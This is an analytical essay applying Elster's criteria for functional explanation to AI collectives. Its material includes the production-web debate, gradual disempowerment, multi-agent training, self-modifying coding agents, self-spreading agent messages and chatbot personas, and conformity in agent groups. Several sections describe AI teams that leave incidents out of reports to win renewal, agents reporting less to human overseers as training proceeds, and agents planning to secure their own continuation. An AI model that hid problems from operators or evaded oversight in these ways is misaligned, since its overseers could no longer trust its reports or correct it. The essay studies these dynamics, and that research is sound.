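Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, thought the AI systems in the stories were failing to serve their owners, which would be an ordinary alignment failure. Christiano asked how a company whose machines all aimed to benefit its shareholders could lose that aim and maximize production instead. He suspected that "maximizing production" only described the combined behavior of many systems, and asked how the goal was implemented if none of them cared about it.

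He could see two ways for something in the web to value production for its own sake. Someone who wanted production as a means to something else might have delegated the work to a system that valued it as an end. This would again be an ordinary alignment failure, and that one system would hold the goal. Or there might be a new "distributed consequentialism", in which something spread across many systems chooses actions for their outcomes, even though no single system has the goal by itself. He pointed out that Critch had not described such a thing or said how it would come about.

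These questions amount to a missing-mechanism objection, but Christiano asked for more than Elster did. Elster was usually willing to grant the effect and asked how it feeds back to its cause. Christiano also asked who or what holds the goal, and how the harm comes about. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. If records showed that the most productive companies expand fastest and that others copy their methods, we would have the feedback mechanism Elster asked for, but we still wouldn't have found anything that aims at production.

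Christiano also noticed that competition forces companies to produce but doesn't force them to *value* production. Suppose one baker loves bread and another bakes only to pay for her daughter's studies. If they bake equally good loaves at the same cost and reinvest the same amount, their bakeries will grow equally fast. Competition could therefore explain why there is so much bread, but it would not show that bakers care more about bread than about their children, or determine what they eventually do with their money. Similarly, a good explanation of why automated companies produce so much would not explain why they stop spending any of the proceeds on people.

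### Failed bargains and competitive advantage

In reply, Critch described a company with an automated chief executive that follows its board's wishes closely. At first the board meets with the system regularly and corrects anything it dislikes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to do without them, even if the system warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder.

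Suppose there are two such companies. If both keep their meetings, each board values the result at 10. If both drop them, each gets 6. If only one drops them, its board gets 12 and the other gets 3. Each board does better by dropping the meetings whatever the other does, so both drop them and get 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the boards' sensible choices explain an outcome that is worse for both and that neither wanted. If this explanation is right, both boards would go back to holding meetings if they could sign and enforce an agreement to do so. A collective that was steering toward faster production would instead tend to find some way around the agreement.

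Critch also gave a different answer, about which kinds of company survive. He thinks that entities that use their resources only to acquire more will tend to beat entities that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. He imagines two competing cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture begins to put efficiency first. This makes A faster and more productive, and by the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer suppress the subculture. B then lets a similar subculture develop to keep up.

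Critch moved between the two answers as though they supported the same conclusion. But they differ greatly in how well they meet Elster's conditions, which require, roughly, that a hidden benefit keep a practice going.

| | Failed bargaining | Competitive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Boards let their systems act without meetings | Companies put all their resources into growth |
| Effect | People lose control of the companies | The companies grow faster |
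| 1. The practice has this effect | Yes | Yes, if the advantage is real |
| 2. The effect benefits the group | No, the boards are worse off | Yes, the companies gain |
| 3. Nobody intends the effect | Yes | Only if they adopted the practice for another reason |
| 4. The group does not recognize it | No, the boards see it and regret it | Only if nobody notices what makes them grow |
| 5. The effect keeps the practice going | No, the speed of rivals does | Yes, if growth spreads the practice |

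Elster would still object to the bargaining answer if speed were chosen as the effect. Speed does benefit each company and keeps it from going back to meetings, but the boards drop the meetings *in order to* gain speed, so he would say that their intentions explain what they do.

The competitive answer could meet all five conditions, as the freight companies did. In Critch's version it doesn't, because the people in culture B see what has made A strong and deliberately allow the same methods. Elster would again call this an intentional explanation. The process would still be selection in the wider sense that gives things proper functions, since people copy a practice because of what it has done elsewhere.

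Even then, the practice would exist because it makes companies grow, not because it harms people. Some of the harm might be part of the explanation, since if replacing workers cuts costs, companies that replace them could spread for that reason. But using up oxygen is a by-product of what the companies do, and competition gives us no reason to think they exist *because* of it. Saying that the web pursues production "at humanity's expense" fails to distinguish harm that helps explain why the companies spread from harm that is only a by-product.

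The story contains another feedback path that doesn't depend on competition between companies. Cheap goods make people dependent on the web, and governments can't close it without fighting those people, so the web keeps producing. If the companies sell cheaply only to win customers, and nobody notices that this dependence protects the companies, all five conditions hold. But in a faster version of the story, automated organizations give homeowners free cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. Those organizations intend the protection, so we can explain it by their plans.

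Critch also had to explain why companies that cannot agree to slow down would cooperate so well on production. He suggested that it is easier to strike bargains over simple objectives, like producing more, than over complicated ones, like safeguarding human values. He also drew on a proposal by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups whose members share values coordinate better. Christiano asked for a concrete case, such as whether Critch expects American and Chinese widget makers to work together more closely than their governments do. He argued that an American company that gives its know-how to a Chinese rival will do worse than one that sells it, so selection would work against this kind of cooperation. Critch replied that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. But two monopolies whose systems care about people could also do this,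 so it doesn't explain why monopolies whose systems don't care about people would win.

### What it costs to care about people

The answer that appeals to competition depends on how much a company loses by caring about people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average and one owner saves only 95%. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold.

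The loss may be even smaller. In the simplest model, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. If the economy grows by a factor *G*, the average saver saves a fraction *S* and our owner saves *s*, then the owner's share is multiplied by *G* raised to the power (*s*/*S* − 1). With Christiano's numbers, the multiplier is 0.69, so the owner loses less than a third of their share. But an owner who saved half of their income would end up with about 1% of their original share. So whether selection eliminates owners who spend money on people depends on what fraction of their income they spend this way. Christiano thought that keeping humans safe, at their present quality of life, would take a small part of a fast-growing economy. Taxes also move money from high savers to low savers, and could offset much of the difference.

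An owner who cares about people can also use what Elster called an indirect strategy, investing everything now to spend it on them later. As long as those people can wait, the owner's wealth will grow just as fast as that of an owner who only wants to accumulate.

Critch agreed that the cost of supporting humans is tiny in the long run. He worried about the early years, when a company might gain a good deal by ignoring human values. Each gain could be too small for regulators to notice, but the total could still be large. Christiano asked where the advantage comes from. Copying can spread a successful way of doing business, but it doesn't explain why that way was successful. Critch's best candidate is speed, since a company that never waits for human approval can close deals sooner. Keeping people in charge would then put a company at a disadvantage, separate from the cost of supporting them.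 Christiano's savings example measures only what an owner spends, so it doesn't settle how large that disadvantage would be.

Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussion, doubted that competition would go unchecked for so long. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two fifths of the world's output and have an even larger share of AI and computing. He argued that these governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and that honest AI advisors would warn them of the danger. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humans died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

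Christiano and Critch never agreed on whether the automated chief executive was misaligned. Christiano thought it plainly was, because it kept its board happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board wanted. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against treating numbers very close to 1 as 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison assumes that small departures accumulate instead of canceling out or getting corrected. If they do accumulate, we can explain the drift by the faults of each system and the missing meetings, without attributing an aim to the web itself.

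### Misalignment without an aim

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar worry and mostly avoids Christiano's questions. It defines alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and applies this to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI systems. An economy becomes misaligned if it satisfies people less, whether or not anything in it aims at some other end. This definition is so broad that a bad harvest would also make an economy less aligned. A critic of AI therefore has to show that AI caused the loss.

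The argument starts with what keeps these systems useful to people today. People steer them openly, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. More importantly, the systems depend on people to function. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of GDP pays for labor. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, which they mostly have because their work is useful to somebody. States also need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, which has given governments a reason to educate them and grant them rights.

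If AI does the work, most people stop earning wages, companies have less reason to make what those people want, and governments have less need for their taxes or consent. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without any deliberate action by AI systems, because people and institutions follow their local incentives. Their main evidence that a state's dependence on its citizens matters is that states funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is useful because these states differ from others in how much they need their citizens' taxes, but it is incomplete. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and other things about them may explain how they treat their citizens.

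Most of the argument therefore concerns an effect. Critch himself later described the production web in a way that requires only an effect. In a 2023 taxonomy of AI risks, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell write that the companies in the web had no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being. An absence of incentives can explain why companies neglect people without assuming that the companies share a goal.

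Some passages do rely on selection. In the simplest, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI. They also say that people who resist such pressures will eventually lose their place to people who don't. This is Critch's competitive answer again, and it needs the same evidence about how much oversight disadvantages a company. If managers drop oversight because they foresee falling behind, their foresight explains the change, even if no company goes bankrupt.

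Their account of culture relies much more on selection. They treat ideas and customs as variants that spread according to how readily people copy them. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Customs that did severe damage usually disappeared when the communities that held them lost out to others, which limited how harmful a culture could become. As with Cohen's ten communities, this would explain only which customs survive, and only if bad customs often cause communities to fail.

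AI could remove this limit. Once AI systems create and pass on much of culture, the variants that spread may be those that AI systems can easily understand and transmit, even if they harm people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

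Sydney has something like a feedback path, since striking conversations led to publicity and publicity led to more training text. But people shared the conversations because they found the character interesting. This fits the older pattern, in which what spreads depends on human attention, better than the new one. Sydney may also be easy to reproduce because earlier writing already contains many volatile characters. To test this, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the Sydney material and one without it, and compare how easily each takes on the role. Vendors now usually modify their models to prevent such behavior, so there is also selection against it.

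A few passages come closer to ascribing aims. Kulveit and colleagues imagine states that optimize for their own persistence and power, and networks of AI systems that "effectively optimize for objectives that are disconnected from human flourishing". Christiano's question about implementation applies here too. A state might act this way because its leaders want to stay in power, or because an AI system that runs part of it has acquired such a goal. Or only the most self-protective states might survive, though this would take many states and a long time. Each explanation would need its own evidence, which the general argument about human dependence doesn't provide.

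The paper also describes a loop between the economy and politics. Companies that profit from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them profit more. The tobacco industry did much the same for decades. This feedback is real and can make a harmful pattern very hard to reverse. But lobbyists know what they are trying to achieve, so companies' intentions, rather than a hidden function, explain the lobbying.

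Skeptics answer the paper much as Christiano answered Critch. They expect people to keep controlling organizations and to have AI representatives that look after their interests. They argue that companies exist to benefit their shareholders, who don't want to end up powerless or dead. If AI systems were aligned with their users, it would be strange if nobody asked them for advice about this or took the advice seriously. The paper's main argument doesn't ascribe a hidden aim to the economy, so the skeptics dispute whether people would lose power at all.

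The reply is stronger for shareholders than for people who live on their wages. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument that owning capital may not be enough, since English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a large head start. They recommend developing AI delegates that can speak for people and remain competitive, but they fear that limiting AI's influence will give up some of its economic value. If only some countries accept this loss, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. That would be selection among countries, but there are only about two hundred of them and they seldom disappear. A government that weakened its rules to keep up with a rival would also be doing so on purpose.

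## Selection and training as feedback mechanisms in AI collectives

Critch never specified which traits make companies in the production web grow, or how those traits spread. We can be more specific about many AI collectives, because people train, score and copy them, and usually keep records. Five processes could make an effect feed back on whatever produced it.

| Process | What varies | What lasts | What carries the effect back |
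|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on a group score | A group's attempts at a task | Changes to the model's weights | The score, which makes the moves in better attempts more likely |
| Evolutionary search over agent designs | The code and tools around a model | Designs in an archive | Test results, which affect which designs have offspring |
| Operators keeping or dropping systems | Deployed systems | Systems that the operator renews or copies | The reports and bills that the operator looks at |
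| Copying of prompts or memories | Texts that agents read and write | Texts in agents' files | Agents or people who pass a text on after reading it |
| Market competition | Companies' AI systems | The systems of companies that grow | Profits, and imitation by rivals |

Any of these processes can give a habit a proper function, but only if the habit lasts because of its effect. The third is the easiest to illustrate with numbers.

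### Teams that hide incidents

A company runs 100 teams of AI agents, each maintaining software for a different client. Problems occur equally often in every team. Twenty teams have a line in their instructions telling them to report only problems that are still open. They fix most problems before writing their reports, so most of their clients' outages never appear. The other 80 teams report everything. Every quarter the company reads the reports and renews the teams that look reliable. It renews 90% of the teams that report only open problems and 60% of the others, then fills the vacancies with copies of randomly chosen survivors.

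After one round, 18 hiding teams and 48 honest ones remain. The 34 new teams come from these in the same proportions, so on average 27% of the teams now hide incidents. The odds of hiding started at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and each round multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Hiding teams make up 56% of the total after four rounds and 94% after ten, even though no team changed its behavior.

We can derive the first step from an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. Let *z* be 1 for a team that hides incidents and 0 for one that doesn't, so that the average of *z* is the share of hiding teams. Let *w* be a team's chance of renewal. Then:

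change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / average *w*

The first term measures selection, or how closely renewal goes with the trait. The second measures transmission, and its Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a team and its successors. Our copies are exact, so the second term is zero. Average *w* is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages, or 0.18 − 0.66 × 0.2 = 0.048. Dividing 0.048 by 0.66 gives 0.073, so the share rises from 20% to 27%.

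If the operator stops reading the reports and renews teams by a lottery that keeps 66% of each kind, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 20% on average. Chance would still typically move the share by three or four percentage points a round, so an observer would need several rounds, or several operators, to be confident that a rise of seven points wasn't due to chance.

We can't infer from a covariance what the operator responded to. If the hiding teams also answered clients faster, and the operator looked only at speed, the equation would give the same 27%, even though hiding had contributed nothing. This is the third-factor problem from Elster's example of resignation in antiquity. The lottery can't solve this problem, because it also breaks the link with speed. A better test would give the operator a list of every team's incidents from an independent audit and leave the teams'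 speed visible. If hiding then stopped spreading, the short reports had been responsible for its spread.

If they were responsible, and if staying in service counts as a benefit to a team, the case meets Elster's five conditions. Teams that leave incidents out stay in service as a result, nobody intends or notices this effect, and staying in service leads the operator to copy those teams.

Elster doubted that selection explains much in societies, because their environment changes too quickly. The second term of the Price equation lets us quantify this effect. Suppose routine updates make a fifth of the teams that hide incidents honest after each round. Selection and correction then balance when 40% of all teams hide incidents. If the updates instead correct a third of the hiding teams each round, hiding eventually dies out, even though the operator still prefers teams that hide.

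### Whose function is it?

In this example, leaving out incidents has a proper function in each hiding team, because the habit exists as a result of getting earlier teams renewed. The same reasoning doesn't show that the whole fleet of 100 teams hides incidents to keep itself in business, since there is only one fleet and nobody kept or copied it in preference to another. The habit could spread through the fleet while ruining it, if clients leave because of outages they were never told about.

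To attribute an aim to the fleet, we would need selection among fleets. Suppose two operators have 100 teams each, and 20 teams in the first fleet and 60 in the second hide incidents, so the overall share is 40%. One round of renewals raises the share in the first fleet to 27% and in the second to 69%. Meanwhile, clients notice the outages themselves and move their business, so the first fleet grows to 150 teams and the second shrinks to 50. The overall share of hiding teams falls to 38%, although it rose within each fleet, because selection among fleets worked against hiding and was stronger than selection among teams.

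Markets can act on whole fleets in this way when clients choose between vendors' complete systems. A company can also copy a fleet of agents far more exactly than it could a department of people. But many markets have only a few vendors, who deliberately imitate one another. In those markets, the vendors' intentions would explain much of what spreads.

Each team is itself an AI collective. Suppose one agent repairs faults and another, which sees only the finished work, writes the report. The report then leaves out incidents because of how the agents divide the work, though neither agent hides anything. Since the operator renews or drops the team as a unit, selection among teams can explain this division of work. So we could truthfully say that the team leaves out incidents because this gets it renewed, but we could not say the same of the fleet or of either agent.

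### Training on a group score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make the moves in better attempts more likely. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to whole organizations of agents. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All the agents run on the same model. The organization gets a single score, and training gives every word the same credit, whichever agent wrote it, without estimating who contributed what. A time limit favors working in parallel.

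Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks held out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Agents also came to review each other's work more often, in 67% of runs, up from 40%. In software projects, the share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11%. The share of opening plans that divided the work by component fell from 71% to 36%, as more organizations planned separate stages for building, testing and reviewing.

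Training of this kind makes it plausible that peer review spread because it raised scores. The model chooses its moves partly at random, so training works like a long series of small experiments, in which a move that makes no difference to the score is neither strengthened nor weakened on average. But the agents share one set of weights, and strengthening one habit can change another, so peer review could also have spread as a side effect. Researchers could check whether peer review raises scores by forbidding reviews in some runs and comparing the results.

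If reviews do raise scores, their function belongs to the organization, because the score acts on the organization as a whole. Other training schemes work at other levels. In its Kimi K2.5 system, the Chinese company Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, which assigns work to the other agents, and left those agents fixed. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a separate reward for each role to the shared one, so a program-writing agent might learn to do well in its own role while making the team's results somewhat worse. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) divides the team's reward according to how much each agent influenced the result, so each agent learns from its own contribution to the team's score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) catalogues 84 works, of which ten use a shared reward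 and fifteen a mixed one. If we know only that a developer trained some agents together, we therefore know little about whether a habit's function belongs to one agent or to the group.

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models go through a form of artificial selection, since training retains the weights that reduce error. They acknowledge an important difference, which is that mutations are random, whereas training changes weights in the direction that lowers the error. They don't think this matters for questions about function, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of what counts as pursuing it normally or abnormally.

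They seem right for Elster's purposes, since he asked for a path from the effect back to its cause, and a directed change provides one. The comparison fits reinforcement learning better than the earlier phase of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text and makes no attempts that training could strengthen or weaken. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, if a share *p* of attempts use some habit, that share changes in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference the habit makes to the average score, which is the covariance in the Price equation. With the incident-hiding numbers, the covariance is again 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048.

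Zarov and colleagues also found an unwanted decline in how much their agents reported to human overseers as training went on. This happened in two of the three scenarios they tested, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack. In the third, about whistleblowing, reporting fell midway through training and then recovered. The agents still almost always refused to do harm, and at every stage of training at least 99% of those in engineering roles refused to sign a doctored safety report. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

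This resembles the hiding teams' behavior and could have the same explanation. Reports to humans take time, so under a deadline silent organizations may have scored slightly higher, which would give silence a proper function. But reporting may also have faded because nothing in training maintained it. Or the agents may have learned to take every problem to a teammate, even when they should have told a human. In either of the last two cases, silence is a by-product. Training the same model without the deadline would help show whether silence was selected for or is a by-product. Zarov and colleagues plan to reward reports to outsiders, which may well fix the problem but wouldn't show what caused it.

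### Breeding better agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used a method closer to breeding. They named their system after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, but they replaced the proof with tests. The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed and only the code evolves.

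In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores badly.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could replace a few words in a file instead of rewriting all of it, and could make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. These features also helped when the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the search had never used. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one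 solved 59.5%.

The new features arose less blindly than mutations do, since each parent had looked at its own failures and proposed a remedy. The parent's proposal might therefore explain why a feature first appeared, and selection might explain why so many later agents have it. Selection acted on individual agent designs but not on the archive, because each experiment had only one archive and the researchers fixed the rules for running it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

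The experiment also bears on Elster's claim that selection cannot pass through a worse state to reach a better one. In rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, a new agent scored lower than its parent, yet one of its descendants outperformed every earlier agent. This resembles the freight depot that could reach its best profit only by first passing through its worst. The difference is that a depot can go bankrupt along the way, while every agent in the archive keeps some chance of having offspring.

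A low score still reduced that chance. The search allowed these detours but did not select them for what they would lead to. The foresight came from the researchers, who built the archive because they expected weak designs to lead to better ones. The version they tested without an archive did worse, but it always built on the newest agent, good or bad, so the comparison doesn't show how well a search would do if it always built on the best agent so far.

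*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, that guides its search by scoring whole clades (an agent and all its descendants). This comes closer to favoring a design for what it leads to, and it moves selection from single agents to lineages. But the search can only score a lineage on descendants that already exist, so it learns only from detours that have already led to improvements.

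### Ideas that agents pass on

Agents also copy texts from one another without any training or an operator selecting the texts. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread by getting the agents that adopt them to pass them on. In one experiment, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages, then lost all memory except what they had written in their files. The researchers planted an ideology in the first agent and followed it through up to ten meetings.

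In some chains the ideology faded while the message spread as well as before. For example, a call for AI rights became little more than a promise to treat the next agent as real. Messages that agents copied word for word kept their content better. The faded versions show that a text can keep spreading after it loses the aim its makers gave it, so someone who found only the last message in such a chain would be wrong to infer from its success that it serves that aim.

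The researchers had selected the messages over many generations for their ability to spread, and the messages shared a peculiar style, with much talk of resonance, consciousness and networks of nodes. Most of this style came from the model that wrote them. When the researchers asked the same model for new messages, without any selection, 29% mentioned resonance, compared with 22% of the selected messages, and 96% mentioned consciousness or persistence, compared with 99%. Other tests suggested that the style does help messages spread somewhat, but selection was not the main reason they had it.

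Outside the laboratory, Papadopoulos and colleagues looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at this kind of spread but no evidence that any had been very successful. In their experiments, a short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

### Personas that spread through people

Lopez (2025) argues in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that some chatbot personas spread through their users. Lopez read the posts of hundreds of Reddit users, perhaps thousands, who believed that their chatbot had "awakened". The personas had a lot in common, including an obsession with spirals and recursion. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge in early April, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many users later posted "seeds" (prompts meant to bring out similar personas) and "spores" (records that let a particular persona continue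 in another chat or model). Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time.

This describes a complete loop from a persona to its user, then to a public post, and then to a new persona. But we don't know how many personas arose this way. Lopez collected cases by hand and found only a few transcripts of how personas began, although these often did begin with a seed. Lopez also thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, because users complained that others had stolen their insights. If so, this weakens the case for spreading. The personas would be alike because the same model tends to produce them, much as the style of the bred messages came from the model that wrote them.

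Lopez considers whether the personas stumbled on a pattern that happens to perpetuate itself or whether they spread themselves deliberately, and finds the first more likely in most cases. The first is a functional explanation and the second an intentional one.

A commenter on the post objected that it neglects what the users believe. The commenter imagined an account of Christianity that describes it as a strange kind of text that infects its hosts, but never mentions that Christians think it is true. Someone who believes that a persona is a mind in distress has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. Another commenter replied that such claims can spread whether or not they are true. The first agreed, but insisted that they spread through people's choices, so we can't predict which will spread without some psychology.

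Elster would have sided with the first commenter. A user who posts a seed to awaken more personas intends that effect, so the case fails Elster's third condition, that the effect be unintended. A functional explanation could still account for why some seeds do better than others, if users copy the ones that work without knowing why they work.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) offers a simpler explanation of one part of the phenomenon. In its formal model, a flattering chatbot can make even a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence increasingly confident in false beliefs, without any copying between users. This could explain why one person's delusion deepens, but not why that person posts seeds.

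Lopez also describes how OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, and brought it back a few days later after users campaigned for it. Users' attachment to the model helped keep it in service, so one of the model's effects fed back through its operator. But the users knew what they wanted and OpenAI knew why it was giving in, so we don't need a hidden function to explain the decision.

*Persona Parasitology* (Douglas, 2026) tries to make the biological comparison testable. It treats a pattern of ideas as the thing that reproduces and the persona as only a symptom of it, so a sincere and kindly persona could still belong to a pattern that harms people. If selection is strong, distinct strains should appear by late 2026, such as some suited to long private relationships and others to attracting attention in public. Douglas would count continued uniformity as evidence against strong selection,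 but allows that differences would take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small.

One commenter replied that these personas have no reproductive loops, because training produces them and companies copy a model's weights without errors. The commenter overlooked the seeds, which people can alter and copy while the weights stay the same. Another commenter raised a more damaging objection, that new cases seemed largely to have stopped once GPT-4o was gone. If personas could easily spread to other models through seeds, they should have persisted after the model that started them was gone.

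### When agents notice what keeps them in service

Suppose that after ten rounds, 94% of the operator's teams hide incidents, still because of one line in their instructions. The agents in one team then learn from the renewal records that teams with short reports survive. If they carry on as before, the explanation stays the same. But if they start leaving out incidents *in order to* be renewed, Elster's third and fourth conditions fail for that team, and its agents become goal-holders. Their intention then explains their behavior, although selection still explains how the habit became common. The same would apply to a manager at the operator who saw the pattern and kept it going because short reports please clients.

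Even if every team did this, that alone would not give the fleet an aim, because each team would be trying to secure its own renewal, possibly at the expense of the others.

The operator could find out whether this has happened by reversing the rule, so that it renews 90% of the honest teams and 60% of the hiding ones, using the audit to tell them apart. Selection alone would reduce the share of hiding teams from 94% to 91% in the first round, and would need ten rounds to bring it back to 20%. Teams that hide incidents to get renewed could start reporting them as soon as they learned of the change. If the operator announced the new rule, though, teams might switch out of obedience, so leaving the new renewal records where the agents could find them, without an announcement, would be better.

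Agents that plan can also accept an early loss for a later gain, which selection cannot do. Reinforcement learning can favor such a trade too, depending on when the score comes. On one set of long tasks, the organizations that Zarov and colleagues trained started more slowly than a single agent because they spent time hiring and planning. Those with two or four specialists overtook it after about 0.4 hours and stayed ahead for the rest of a twelve-hour window. Training can favor an early loss like this one because the gain arrives before the final score.

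Training that scores each run separately cannot directly favor doing badly in one run to gain something in a later one. A model that has learned to plan might do this anyway, just as people save for their grandchildren although natural selection has no foresight. Trained systems can therefore overcome the limit that Elster described, but they do so by planning, and the plan then explains why they accept the early loss. If a group of agents repeatedly accepts losses that lead to gains only after the period its training scored, we have some reason to look for a goal-holder among them.

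Planning and selection can also work together. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argued that an AI system can design a message to suit its readers, without waiting for better versions to spread. Douglas replied that human culture mixes the two, since people long kept useful ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked, and tentatively expected selection to strongly shape AI personas too. To measure its effect, researchers could have a model write a hundred seeds, let users copy and alter them for several months, and then test the surviving versions against the originals on new users. If the survivors spread no better than the originals, selection has not improved on the model's design.

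## Stable group behavior that is not a goal: conformity, shared training and human direction

A pattern in a group of AI systems can last without any selection because the agents follow each other. De Marzo and colleagues had copies of one model choose between two sides of a question. Their experiments are the clearest case because the researchers could write down the rule the agents followed. Someone who saw only the result might think the group was defending a position.

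### How a group gets stuck

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from abortion to cats versus dogs. At each step, they showed one randomly chosen agent a shuffled list of the others' opinions and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, even of their own last answer, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing.

Call the two opinions A and B, and let *m* be the share of agents on A minus the share on B. It runs from −1, when everyone is on B, to 1, when everyone is on A. For nearly all models and questions, the chance that an agent picked A was close to

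P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and at β = 0 it picks at random. The number *h* is the model's bias, which is positive if the model leans toward A when the others are evenly split. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with each other while an outside field pulls them one way.

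The group settles when the share of agents on A equals the chance that the next agent picks A, which happens when *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. When β is 2 and *h* is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split picks A about 69% of the time, so a group that starts evenly split moves toward A and ends with about 99% of its agents there. For the same values, the equation has another stable solution at *m* ≈ −0.87, where about 94% of the agents are on B. The table shows what happens in a group of 50.

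| Agents on B | Share on A now | Chance that the next agent picks A | The group moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 69% | toward A |
| 32 | 36% | 42% | toward A |
| 42 | 16% | 13% | toward B |
| 47 | 6% | 6% | hardly at all |

If we move five agents in the stuck group from B to A, the group drifts back, but if we move fifteen, it switches to A. The tipping point is at about 72% of agents on B.

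A group can get stuck like this only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough. The limit is

|*h*| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.27 when β is 2. At that limit, the stuck state and the tipping point merge. With a bias of 0.3, even a group that started entirely on B would drift to A. The theory strictly applies to very large groups. In a group of 50, enough agents could eventually switch by chance to free it, but De Marzo and colleagues found that stuck groups stay stuck for a very long time.

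By this measure, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. The researchers checked the limit on 20 random opinion pairs per model, starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavors. The limit correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the favored side.

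These percentages are the share of questions on which a group could get stuck if it started on the wrong side. They don't measure how often real groups start there. They also depend somewhat on the prompt. The S-shape held across five wordings, but some questions moved from one side of the limit to the other. The commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, were small versions from 2025, run with reasoning off or at a minimum. A model that reasons before answering might follow the majority less. But larger models in the same family tended to follow it more, and bias tended to weaken as groups grew from 20 agents to 500.

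### Adding stubborn agents and taking them away

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On gender self-identification versus biological sex classification, 35 stubborn agents pushed a group of 50 to the side it disfavored, and the group stayed there after they were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group went back to favoring renewable energy once the stubborn agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

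When the researchers gradually raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents, the group switched sides at a different point on the way up than on the way down. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that the group's present state depends on its past, even though no agent remembers anything. The theory predicted the switching points well on average.

In the worked case, with β at 2 and *h* at 0.2, its formula implies that someone who wanted to trap 50 ordinary agents in B would need about 20 stubborn supporters of B to push them there from A. It would take only about three stubborn supporters of A to bring them back.

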